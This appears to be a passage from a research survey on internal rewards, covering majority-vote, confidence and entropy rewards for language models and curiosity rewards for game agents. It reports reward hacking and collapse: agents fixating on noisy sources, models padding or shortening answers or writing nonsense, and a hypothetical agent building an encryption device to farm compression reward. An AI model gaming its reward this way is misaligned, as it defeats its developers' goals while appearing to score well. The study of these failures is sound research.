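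Because questions share parameters, training on other questions can also offset a question's wrong votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates produced by majority votes with those produced by correct answers. In the batches they measured, a question's own votes accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its output, and the other questions in the batch supplied the rest. If the errors in the votes are unrelated, they mostly cancel. A hundred unrelated errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error, while a hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times one. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson et al. could analyse 76 questions with a wrong majority. They estimated that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of these.

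This is good evidence against using the single-question theorem to predict the outcome for each question in a large batch. It does not show that votes work as well as correct answers over a whole run, since the model that Wilson and colleagues trained on correct answers still ended ahead. Errors also fail to cancel when they follow a pattern. Reversing up to 30 percent of the correct rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same fraction by a rule common to all questions did not. A misconception that affects many questions would be a patterned error, as would the shared bias in Ding's model.

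### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent collapse with exploration, which here means any part of the training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong it has to be for a single question with n possible answers. Their simplest case uses an agreement reward that differs a little from a majority vote. Each answer earns the probability that another sample matches it, so an answer with a 40 percent share earns 0.4. Exploration of strength c pulls every share toward 1/n. The model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into shares, and training changes the score of answer i at the rate

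p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i),

where p_i is the answer's share and S is the sum of all the squared shares, which equals the average reward.

Suppose all the shares are equal except that one answer has a tiny lead f. The reward raises that answer's score at a rate of about f/n, and exploration lowers it at a rate of cf. The lead grows if c is below 1/n and disappears if c is above it, so 1/n is the lower boundary.

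The upper boundary comes from policies on which one answer has share M and the rest are equal. There, the reward and exploration balance when

c = (n/(n − 1)) × M(1 − M).

Since M(1 − M) is never more than 1/4, no such balance exists once c exceeds n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.278, and they separate three regimes:

- Below 0.1, one answer takes over from almost any starting point, and it is the answer that began with the largest share. At c = 0.05, it ends with about 95 percent.
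- Between 0.1 and 0.278, the outcome depends on the start. At c = 0.2, with the other answers equal, a leader that starts at 20 percent sinks back to 10 percent, but one that starts at 30 percent grows to about 76 percent.
- Above 0.278, every starting point leads to ten equal shares of 10 percent.

Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early, before any answer has a lead. Strong exploration has a drawback, since a model that gives ten answers equal shares is guessing. The boundaries also depend on the reward. Hwang and Hwang computed boundaries of about 0.36 and 0.77 for majority votes among 16 samples, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward in groups of the same size. In their analysis, raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, changes only the speed of collapse.

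No setting of c lets a right answer overtake a wrong one that starts ahead. To overtake it, the right answer would first have to reach the same score. But the reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, so under the equation, two answers with equal scores at one moment must have equal scores at every moment, earlier as well as later. That contradicts the assumption that the wrong answer started ahead. The proof covers a single question without sampling noise. Chance variation in the votes or the influence of other questions can still change the order, as can a verifier, because it treats right and wrong answers differently.

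Exploration can, however, keep the right answer among the samples, where a verifier might find it. Hwang and Hwang tested this with a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient b times −ln of the answer's share of the vote. When a model has nearly collapsed onto one answer, a group of G samples typically contains G − 1 copies of that answer and one other. The leading answer earns a reward of 1 for winning the vote, but the other answer's bonus is larger by b ln(G − 1). The rare answer does better once b exceeds 1/ln(G − 1), or 0.514 for groups of eight. In training runs, the threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.6. Many training programs divide rewards by their spread within each group, and adding the bonus after this division raised the threshold to between 1.2 and 1.8.

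These runs used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. With b = 0.6, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71 percent of problems, compared with 56 percent without the bonus, so the bonus preserved some right answers that training on votes would have removed. However, a single sample was right less often with the bonus (37 percent) than without it (48 percent). A separate grading model then picked one of 32 new samples for each problem. Its picks were right 57 percent of the time with the bonus, 53 percent without it, and 60 percent when it chose from the untrained model's samples, so with this way of choosing an answer, the model was more accurate before training.

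## Experiments: agents rewarded for curiosity

Since 1990, researchers have built agents that earn reward for curiosity, so this internal reward has a longer experimental record than any based on confidence or votes. Developers usually reward curiosity to get an agent to places where it can learn something useful, rather than for its own sake. The experiments show when this works and when curiosity leads the agent somewhere useless.

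### Reward for prediction error

The usual design gives the agent a second network, called a forward model, which predicts what the agent will observe next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward at step t as

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t).

Here x_t is the current observation, a_t is the action, and φ turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The reward is higher when the forward model assigned the outcome a lower probability. In practice, the reward was the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖². The forward model keeps learning from what the agent sees, so its errors shrink in familiar places and the reward there fades.

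A curiosity reward helps most when external reward is rare, because an agent that never comes across external reward has nothing to learn from. Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

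The main experiment in "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (Burda et al., 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, with no external reward, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. The game score was used only to evaluate the agents. The experiment also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal reveals part of the task. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only with 1 point for every step it stayed alive would get a high score.

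The curious agent, using the better of two feature sets, outscored a randomly acting one in 75 percent of the Atari games. Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games the agent scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Breakout, each missing brick makes the remaining pattern harder to predict, and losing sends the agent back to a wall it has seen many times, so it earns more curiosity reward by staying alive and hitting bricks. The Mario agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and progress tend to coincide.

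Rewarding curiosity doesn't always lead to high game scores. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. In Pong, games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent kept the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game software malfunctioned. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the intended goal. It does if the designers wanted an agent that wins at Pong, but Burda and colleagues wanted to see what curiosity alone would produce, and they list the rallies among its successes.

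### The noisy television

A prediction error can also come from something that nobody could predict. Suppose a television switches to one of 16 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect forward model gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press earns log₂ 16, or 4 bits, even though the agent learns nothing after the first few presses. Two of Aslanides's simulated knowledge-seeking agents got stuck on noise in a similar way. A forward model that is too simple, or that lacks some of the relevant information, will also keep making errors, even when nothing is truly random.

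Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents that trained for long enough eventually reached the goal consistently. These agents also earned the external reward for reaching the goal, which probably helped them leave the television.

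The same problem soon turned up in a game without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the score of Montezuma's Revenge plus a reward for prediction error. The player explores a maze of rooms and rarely finds points. To stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves, the researchers made the game repeat the previous action at random times. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of these repeats, the forward model could not learn to predict whether a step near the boundary would take the agent across, so it kept making errors and the agent kept collecting reward.

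### Reward for learning progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for reducing its prediction error, which was meant to fix this problem. The reward for a visit is the error before it minus the error after the agent has learned from it. If the error stays at 1 in front of pure noise but halves with each visit to a learnable corridor, the agent earns nothing for the noise and half its previous error for each visit to the corridor.

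| Place | Error reward on visits 1, 2, 3 | Total for 10 visits | Progress reward on visits 1, 2, 3 | Total for 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Learnable corridor | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | about 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | about 1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error earns the most by staying with the noise, while an agent rewarded for reducing that error earns more in the corridor. The successive reductions in one place add up to the first error minus the last, so the total reward for progress there can't exceed the initial error.

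This limit holds only if the agent loses reward when its error goes up. Suppose chance makes the measured error alternate between 1.5 and 0.5. If the reward counts improvements and ignores setbacks, the agent earns 1 on every second visit without learning anything. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues made a related criticism in 2007. They argued that Schmidhuber's early system was sensitive to chance because it compared errors just before and after a single experience. Schmidhuber replied in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) that the system was designed to handle this case. One version used a separate network to learn the expected change in the predictor's output, and under noise the changes cancel out. He added that the problem disappears if the old and new predictors are both tested on everything the agent has observed.

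However, testing on the whole history takes a lot of computation, and the working systems Schmidhuber describes used only part of the history. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a predictor may then get worse on older data without anyone noticing. That would leave a loophole, since an agent could forget one corridor while learning another, then go back and earn the same progress reward again.

Oudeyer and colleagues built their own version, which divides the agent's situations into regions and sends the agent to the region where predicted progress is fastest. According to Schmidhuber, this method looks only one step ahead, so a small immediate gain will outweigh much larger gains later.

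*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around noise an open problem and proposes another reward based on learning progress. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the problem to rewards that don't separate ignorance, which experience reduces, from irreducible randomness. Such a reward may never fade, in which case it can permanently change which behaviour is best. Suppose developers multiply the curiosity reward by 0.01 before adding it to the external reward. A television that gives a curiosity reward of 1 per step would then add 0.01 per step, so 200 steps in front of it would add 2, twice the reward for reaching a goal worth 1. Developers can shrink the multiplier over time, but they have to judge when the agent has explored enough.

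### Changing what the agent predicts

Another approach keeps the error reward but changes the prediction task, and its success depends heavily on the choice of features φ. Burda and colleagues found that predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment where they compared features, probably because most of the error came from small, irrelevant details. One alternative learns features by looking at two successive observations and working out which action the agent took between them. Such features should keep what the agent can control and discard the rest, such as random flicker in the background. Agents using them did better than agents using the features of a fixed random network in 55 percent of the Atari games, and transferred better from a daytime Mario level to a night-time one.

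But the television in the maze slowed agents with both kinds of feature. Because the agent controlled the channel, a change of picture was evidence of which action it had taken, so features learned from actions could include information about the screen.

Random network distillation rewards curiosity without predicting the future. It uses a target network, whose weights are set at random and then frozen, and a predictor network, which learns to copy the target's output for each observation x. The reward is the copying error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The error is high for observations unlike those the predictor has trained on. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor is learning a deterministic function. Flipping a coin soon stops earning reward, because the predictor learns the target's output for both faces. A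 screen with an endless supply of different images could still keep the agent watching for longer, since each image is a new input.

Burda and colleagues compared this method on six Atari games with an error reward based on predicting the next observation, and with training on the game score alone. These are the mean scores at the end of training:

| Game | Score alone | With next-observation error | With random network distillation | Average human |
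|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that went back and forth between two rooms did much worse than an agent with no curiosity reward. In Venture, the same kind of reward raised the score from 0 to above the human average. Anyone who had tested the reward only on Venture would have thought it worked well.

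Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The reward also gave the agent too little reason to plan ahead. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them for points straight away, which the agent rarely did.

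### The dispute over compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) later extended learning progress to everything an agent has observed. He proposed that an agent store its whole history, keep looking for shorter ways to encode it, and earn reward for the number of bits each improvement saves. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of many falling objects. The agent gets no reward for staying in a dark room, where the observations already have a short encoding, or for watching white noise, which can't be compressed. Schmidhuber argues that this drive explains much of science, art, music and humour.

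Schmidhuber presented the idea in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected during questions and retold the exchange in a 2016 talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He argued that science does earn this reward, but that the agent would earn far more by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key.

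Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a secret 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent has to store about a million bits. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace them with the key and a short decryption program, which saves nearly a million bits. The agent has learned nothing useful, and it can start again with a new key. The limit on progress reward doesn't help, because each stream gives reward only once but the device can keep producing new streams. The agent doesn't need to tamper with the measurement, since the compressor really has improved on its data.

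*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) gives a similar objection, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. A program expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2n bits that appears random. Once the agent sees the seed, it can store the seed instead of the sequence, which saves n bits, so a larger n gives a larger reward.

Looks also worked out when the objection fails. If computing time is ignored, the agent can encode the sequence from the start as a program that tries every seed until one fits, so seeing the seed saves no bits. If time counts only through its logarithm, seeing the seed saves about log n bits. But Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed, so the objection stands for them. Looks suggests giving such sequences no weight and giving positive weight to data such as books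 and faces. That would block the trick, but someone would have to specify which data matter, and the original idea would lose its simplicity.

The strength of this objection depends on what Schmidhuber was claiming. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reports that in the talk he proposed compression gain as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. The encryption device is a convincing objection to that claim. The 2008 paper makes the more modest claim that the real goal of many systems is to solve externally given problems, with curiosity as an aid. In his 2010 review, Schmidhuber also admits that curiosity can reduce external reward in some environments, but assumes that the real world is "benign enough" that this won't matter much. That assumption is reasonable for an agent watching apples fall, but less so for one that can build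 part of its own environment.

### Novelty rewards in language models

A language model produces its own environment in one sense, because its curiosity reward depends on text it wrote itself. Random words are very surprising, so they have the same effect as the television. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can inflate its novelty score by writing incoherent text.

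*CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability. An unlimited bonus might favour improbable but poor answers, a risk the paper calls reward hacking, so *CDE* caps the bonus at 1/κ of the size of the task reward. If κ is 4, a correct answer worth 1 can score at most 1.25 and a wrong answer worth −1 can score at most −0.75, so even a very improbable wrong answer scores below a correct one.

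*ExTra* (2026) is stricter. It compares each answer with earlier ones and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct, so a new kind of mistake earns no novelty reward. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits its bonus to correct answers. It measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the standard of novelty doesn't shift during training. In its small pilot runs, some alternatives that rewarded uncertainty performed worse than the baseline, which is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

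These safeguards need a verifier or an answer key. Zhang and colleagues had neither. They added a curiosity reward to a self-consistency reward to stop the model's answers from becoming too alike, and they included a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens could not dominate the curiosity score. The penalty closes that loophole, but it does not distinguish new correct arguments from new wrong ones.

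Curiosity signals can also be used as penalties. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that write several answers and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. It uses the error of a predictor network, as in random network distillation, to detect answers unlike those the predictor has seen. Exploring agents are rewarded for this error, but here it counts against an answer, because the scoring model may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers. The paper reports that this can reduce reward hacking.

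### What small environments make possible

Burda and colleagues knew the television in the maze was random because they had put it there. They could train the same agent with and without it, and so attribute the slower learning to it. They also knew where the goal was and could see whether the agent reached it. With a language model, it is much harder to say which surprising sentences contain something worth learning.

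Designers can count visits instead of measuring prediction errors if an environment is small enough to list all its states and the agent can always tell which one it is in. They can set the reward for the nth visit to a state at 1/n, so the hundredth visit gives a reward of 0.01 however unpredictable the next state is. This guarantees that the reward fades. In a game played from images, or in written text, most states occur at most once, so simple counts are almost useless for identifying new states, and designers have to use a network to estimate novelty.

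The agents in these games could move, jump and change channels, but they had no way to rewrite their predictors or build an encryption device. The experiments therefore give direct evidence that an agent can find an existing source of useless reward through ordinary training, but they don't test whether it would create one.

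## Experiments: language models rewarded for confidence or agreement

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, but train a language model on an internal reward that does not depend on those answers. At each step, the model answers every question in a batch several times. A program scores each response by agreement or confidence, and training increases the probability of responses that scored above the average for their question. The researchers also train a second copy of the model on the same questions with rewards for correct answers, then test both copies on competition problems that neither trained on.

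Many teams compute "above the average" with GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of the responses to a question and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose five of eight responses agree, so each of the five gets a majority-vote reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so training raises the probability of each of the five with a weight of about 0.77 and lowers that of each of the other three with a weight of about 1.29. Once all eight agree, every reward equals the mean and the question stops changing the model.

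### Self-rewarded training

Shafayat and colleagues call their version self-rewarded training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, answered 16 questions 32 times each and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority vote. The training sets were 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mostly from a competition training site.

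Training on majority votes matched training on correct answers on two sets, MATH and AIME. On DAPO, the vote-trained model's accuracy at first rose about as fast as the label-trained model's, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the label-trained model kept improving. The vote-trained model reached about 75 percent of the label-trained model's final accuracy. The match on MATH also depended on when training stopped, because accuracy collapsed there too when the team trained for more than two passes through the problems.

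After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model gave the answer 1 to every question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and answered 1. Before training, it had begun by working out that the square root must be a multiple of 5 no larger than 44, which leads to the correct answer, 8. Other responses had similar fragments around the answer 1. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had no incentive to keep the rest of the text meaningful.

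When accuracy collapsed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model jumped along with the internal reward. Both can be measured without an answer key, so a developer could watch for such jumps, but a slower decline in accuracy might not produce one. The randomness of the text is a less reliable sign because it was very high in these collapsed responses but fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, faster than it did under training on correct answers.

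### Five rewards compared

To test whether the problem was specific to voting, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five internal rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | What earns a higher score | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are, on average, far from equal across the vocabulary | Gradual decline |
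| Trajectory-level entropy | A higher average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Less uncertainty, on average, about each next token | Repetition |
| Probability | A higher product of the probabilities of all the tokens written | Ever shorter answers |

Accuracy rose and then fell in each case, but each formula could be exploited in a different way. Multiplying probabilities penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. Averaging log-probabilities removes that penalty but rewards padding. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 300 repeated tokens at 0.99 each raises the average to −0.06, although the extra text contributes nothing.

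*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures in its own runs. One question asked for m + n, where m/n is a continued fraction in lowest terms. The model trained on majority votes correctly derived 109/33 and the sum 142, then gave 0 as its final answer, just as the model in the sucrose example did. The model trained on entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

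Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, with no collapse during one pass through the data. He and colleagues then tried to delay collapse further by changing the training settings. With majority voting, they found:

- With 32 samples per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it stayed stable for the whole pass.
- Splitting each batch of 64 into updates on single items caused collapse within 20 steps. The model changed between updates, so the votes no longer came from the model in training.
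- A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.
- A sampling temperature of 1.0 worked best. Lower temperatures made training unstable, and a higher one delayed the decline but lowered the peak.

The sample-size result is surprising because a larger vote estimates the model's most common answer more reliably. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote also pushes the model harder toward that answer. A developer who takes more samples to get better labels may therefore cause collapse sooner.

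Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that tuning affects only its timing. The evidence is strong for majority voting with this model and these problems, but it does not show that collapse is inevitable in general. With self-certainty, for instance, accuracy neither collapsed nor improved much, whatever the number of samples.

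### What changes on a single problem

To test whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time. Each run had 100 steps with eight samples per step, and rewarded a high average log-probability. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

Training changed whether the greedy answer was right in only 3 of the 25 cases. Two went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, but the answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In the two cases that improved, the highest-scoring sample was usually correct even though the greedy answer was not, so the reward favored a correct answer that the model could already produce.

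The researchers then picked six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two other problems. Training reinforced the wrong answers on the six, but the greedy answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. He and colleagues infer that training on one problem can raise the model's confidence on others, which helps if its confident answers to those problems tend to be correct. The test was favourable, however, because the two test problems were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly.

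A larger version of the experiment used 32 DAPO problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. Only one or two votes per step matched the correct answer early in training, and none did after step 100. Accuracy on separate competition problems still rose, which correct labels can't explain because there were almost none. It is also unclear whether the votes caused the gain. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* notes that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones in other experiments.

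### Small or easy sets of problems

Collapse depends strongly on the number of training problems. He et al. varied this number from 32 to 16,384 but trained every run for 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while in runs with 512 or more, the internal reward rose as accuracy fell. In three repetitions with different random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

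Several explanations are plausible, and the size experiment does not distinguish between them. He et al. propose that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Shafayat et al. suggest that the reward signal disappears once the model answers every question in a small set consistently, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions that it answers inconsistently. Ding's model of a bias common to many questions also predicts a critical number of problems.

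The difficulty of the training problems matters as well as their number. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, for three passes, or nearly 1,100 steps. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy became comparable to that of a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. Choosing easy problems by how often the starting model was right worked, and so did choosing them by the share of its answers that agreed with the majority, which needs no labels. The internal reward soon levelled off near 0.9, so the model probably had little left to gain by making its answers more consistent. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training might still cause collapse.

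Early stopping also works with few labels. Holding out 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to peak accuracy, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.

### Training on the test questions

In test-time reinforcement learning, introduced by Yuxin Zuo and colleagues in 2025, the model trains by majority vote on the unlabelled test questions before answering them. A test is usually small, so the risk of collapse is lower. He et al. trained their 1.7B model this way on 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Its accuracy on those problems rose and stayed up, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on.

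The gains can exceed what the single-question theory allows. If training only moved each question toward its initial majority answer, the accuracy of one response could rise no higher than the accuracy of the starting model's vote. He and colleagues tested this on the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

| Model | Starting model, vote of 1,024 samples | Average single response after training |
|---|---|---|
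| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

On a test this short, the larger model's gain equals about five more problems solved. Wilson and colleagues cite a result on 500 MATH problems, where training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. In their own runs, problems outside the training set whose majority answer was initially wrong gained a correct majority about three times as often as they would have from resampling alone. This is real improvement measured against an answer key, and it must come from training on other problems, since voting on one question adds no information about which answer is right.

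Shafayat and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared majority votes before and after test-time training. The gains were limited but noticeable, and were bigger on larger test sets. They saw no collapse on AIME 2024, where accuracy stayed high even though the model settled on one response to nearly every question and the internal reward levelled off.

### The starting model

He and colleagues trained different models with the same reward and problems and saw very different results. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward matches the reward based on the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell nearly to zero by step 200. Reward accuracy stayed above 80 percent throughout for a Qwen model of the same size that had been trained further on examples of reasoning.

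"When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?" attributes such differences largely to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen models could benefit from internal rewards in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, but Llama models could not. Llama-3.2-3B improved under the same kind of reward after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and then on examples with explicit reasoning. Strong earlier training did not make the gains permanent, though, since the model that answered 0 to the sucrose question was also a Qwen model trained on science.

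In two comparisons, the larger model collapsed sooner: Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before the 1.7B version, and an 8B model from the Llama family collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to errors in the reward, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. When Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen3-14B-Base, the model collapsed on the full DAPO set, avoided collapse on the easy third of DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME.

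In late 2026, Wilson and colleagues compared majority-vote and correct-answer updates in five Qwen and Llama models of 1.7B to 8B parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the directions of the two updates in any model at the start of training. This helps explain why the early gains recur across models. It is less reassuring about long training, because small differences can accumulate. None of these experiments used a model larger than 14B, so they do not show when, or whether, a much larger model would collapse.

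He and colleagues defined the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Across seven models, those that collapsed later under majority voting tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Finding the collapse step for all seven took about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the ordinary training runs, so a developer could use it to choose a starting model with less computation.

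This measurement requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it does not. Their definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the majority-vote reward with the correct one. A developer without an answer key would have to use some other sign of collapse, such as the jump in internal reward, and check that it ranks models the same way.

### Separating the votes from the model being trained

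Training changes the votes that determine the reward, so one remedy is to take the votes from a source that training doesn't affect. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem and stored the results as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that of self-rewarded training. The labels were no more correct than the starting model's votes, but the policy could no longer raise its reward by changing them.

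Co-rewarding tries to keep the labels independent while letting them improve. Zhang and colleagues built three versions:

- Rephrased questions: another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other.
- Slow teacher: a second copy of the model supplies the votes. At each step, it keeps between 99 and 99.99 percent of its old weights and takes the rest from the model in training.
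- Combined: the slow teacher votes on one wording to label the other.

The teacher changes more slowly as training proceeds. When it keeps 99 percent of its weights at each step, about 69 steps replace half of its original weights, but at 99.99 percent this would take about 6,900 steps. The feedback loop therefore remains, with a long delay.

These are the percent accuracies of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AIME is the hardest of the four tests.

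| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.8 | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 87.2 | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Majority vote | 91.7 | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Self-certainty | 77.6 | 82.0 | 49.9 | 15.0 |
| Entropy | 80.8 | 79.4 | 45.5 | 15.0 |
| Rephrased questions | 88.0 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slow teacher | 94.0 | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Combined | 92.3 | 81.6 | 53.8 | 17.7 |

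The slow teacher did better than the majority vote on all four tests. It also beat training on correct answers on GSM8K, but training on correct answers did clearly better on the three harder tests. The GSM8K comparison needs care because the untrained model scored only 27.8 percent on that test, compared with 72.4 percent on the harder MATH500. This suggests that much of the GSM8K gain came from learning to present answers properly rather than from better arithmetic.

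Training with rephrased questions stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, probably because the current model still produced all the votes. The slow teacher avoided collapse on both. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, accuracy fell from 94.0 to 88.4 percent on GSM8K and from 54.4 to 51.7 percent on AMC, so letting the labels improve helped somewhat. The slow teacher might still fail in longer training. The published training curves cover only about 300 steps of 128 questions, or about 38,000 questions, while the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues processed about 64,000 before it collapsed.

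### Other remedies

A reward can also depend on the reasoning that led to an answer. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a different team, Zhang and colleagues, measured how probable each candidate answer was after every step of a response. They had noticed that when a response was correct, its final answer usually became the most probable candidate early and remained so. Their reward therefore rises with the share of steps at which the response's final answer is the most probable, and falls if the last exception comes late. In a ten-step response, for example, the final answer might be the most probable at eight steps, with the last exception at the fifth.

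Trained with this reward and a curiosity bonus, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2 percent on MATH, compared with 51.8 percent after GRPO training on correct answers and 47.0 percent before training. In the extreme case, the reward has the same weakness as majority voting. If a model always answers 0, every step leads consistently to that answer.

Another option is to intervene when correct answers are about to disappear. Yang and colleagues describe TTRL-Guard, a method that monitors the distribution of votes for signs of this and acts before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. They add that such safeguards reduce the tendency to confirm existing beliefs, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

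Hwang and Hwang's rare-answer bonus has a similar purpose, and it largely prevented collapse. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer took at least 95 percent of the samples, and excluded problems that began near that point or often produced no answer. Over six random seeds, 66 to 79 percent of the remaining problems had collapsed by step 200 without the bonus, compared with at most 2 percent with it. The model with the bonus also wrote longer solutions. The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but made single samples less accurate. Single-sample accuracy ended barely above the 35 percent measured before training, so avoiding collapse is not enough to show that a remedy has improved the model.

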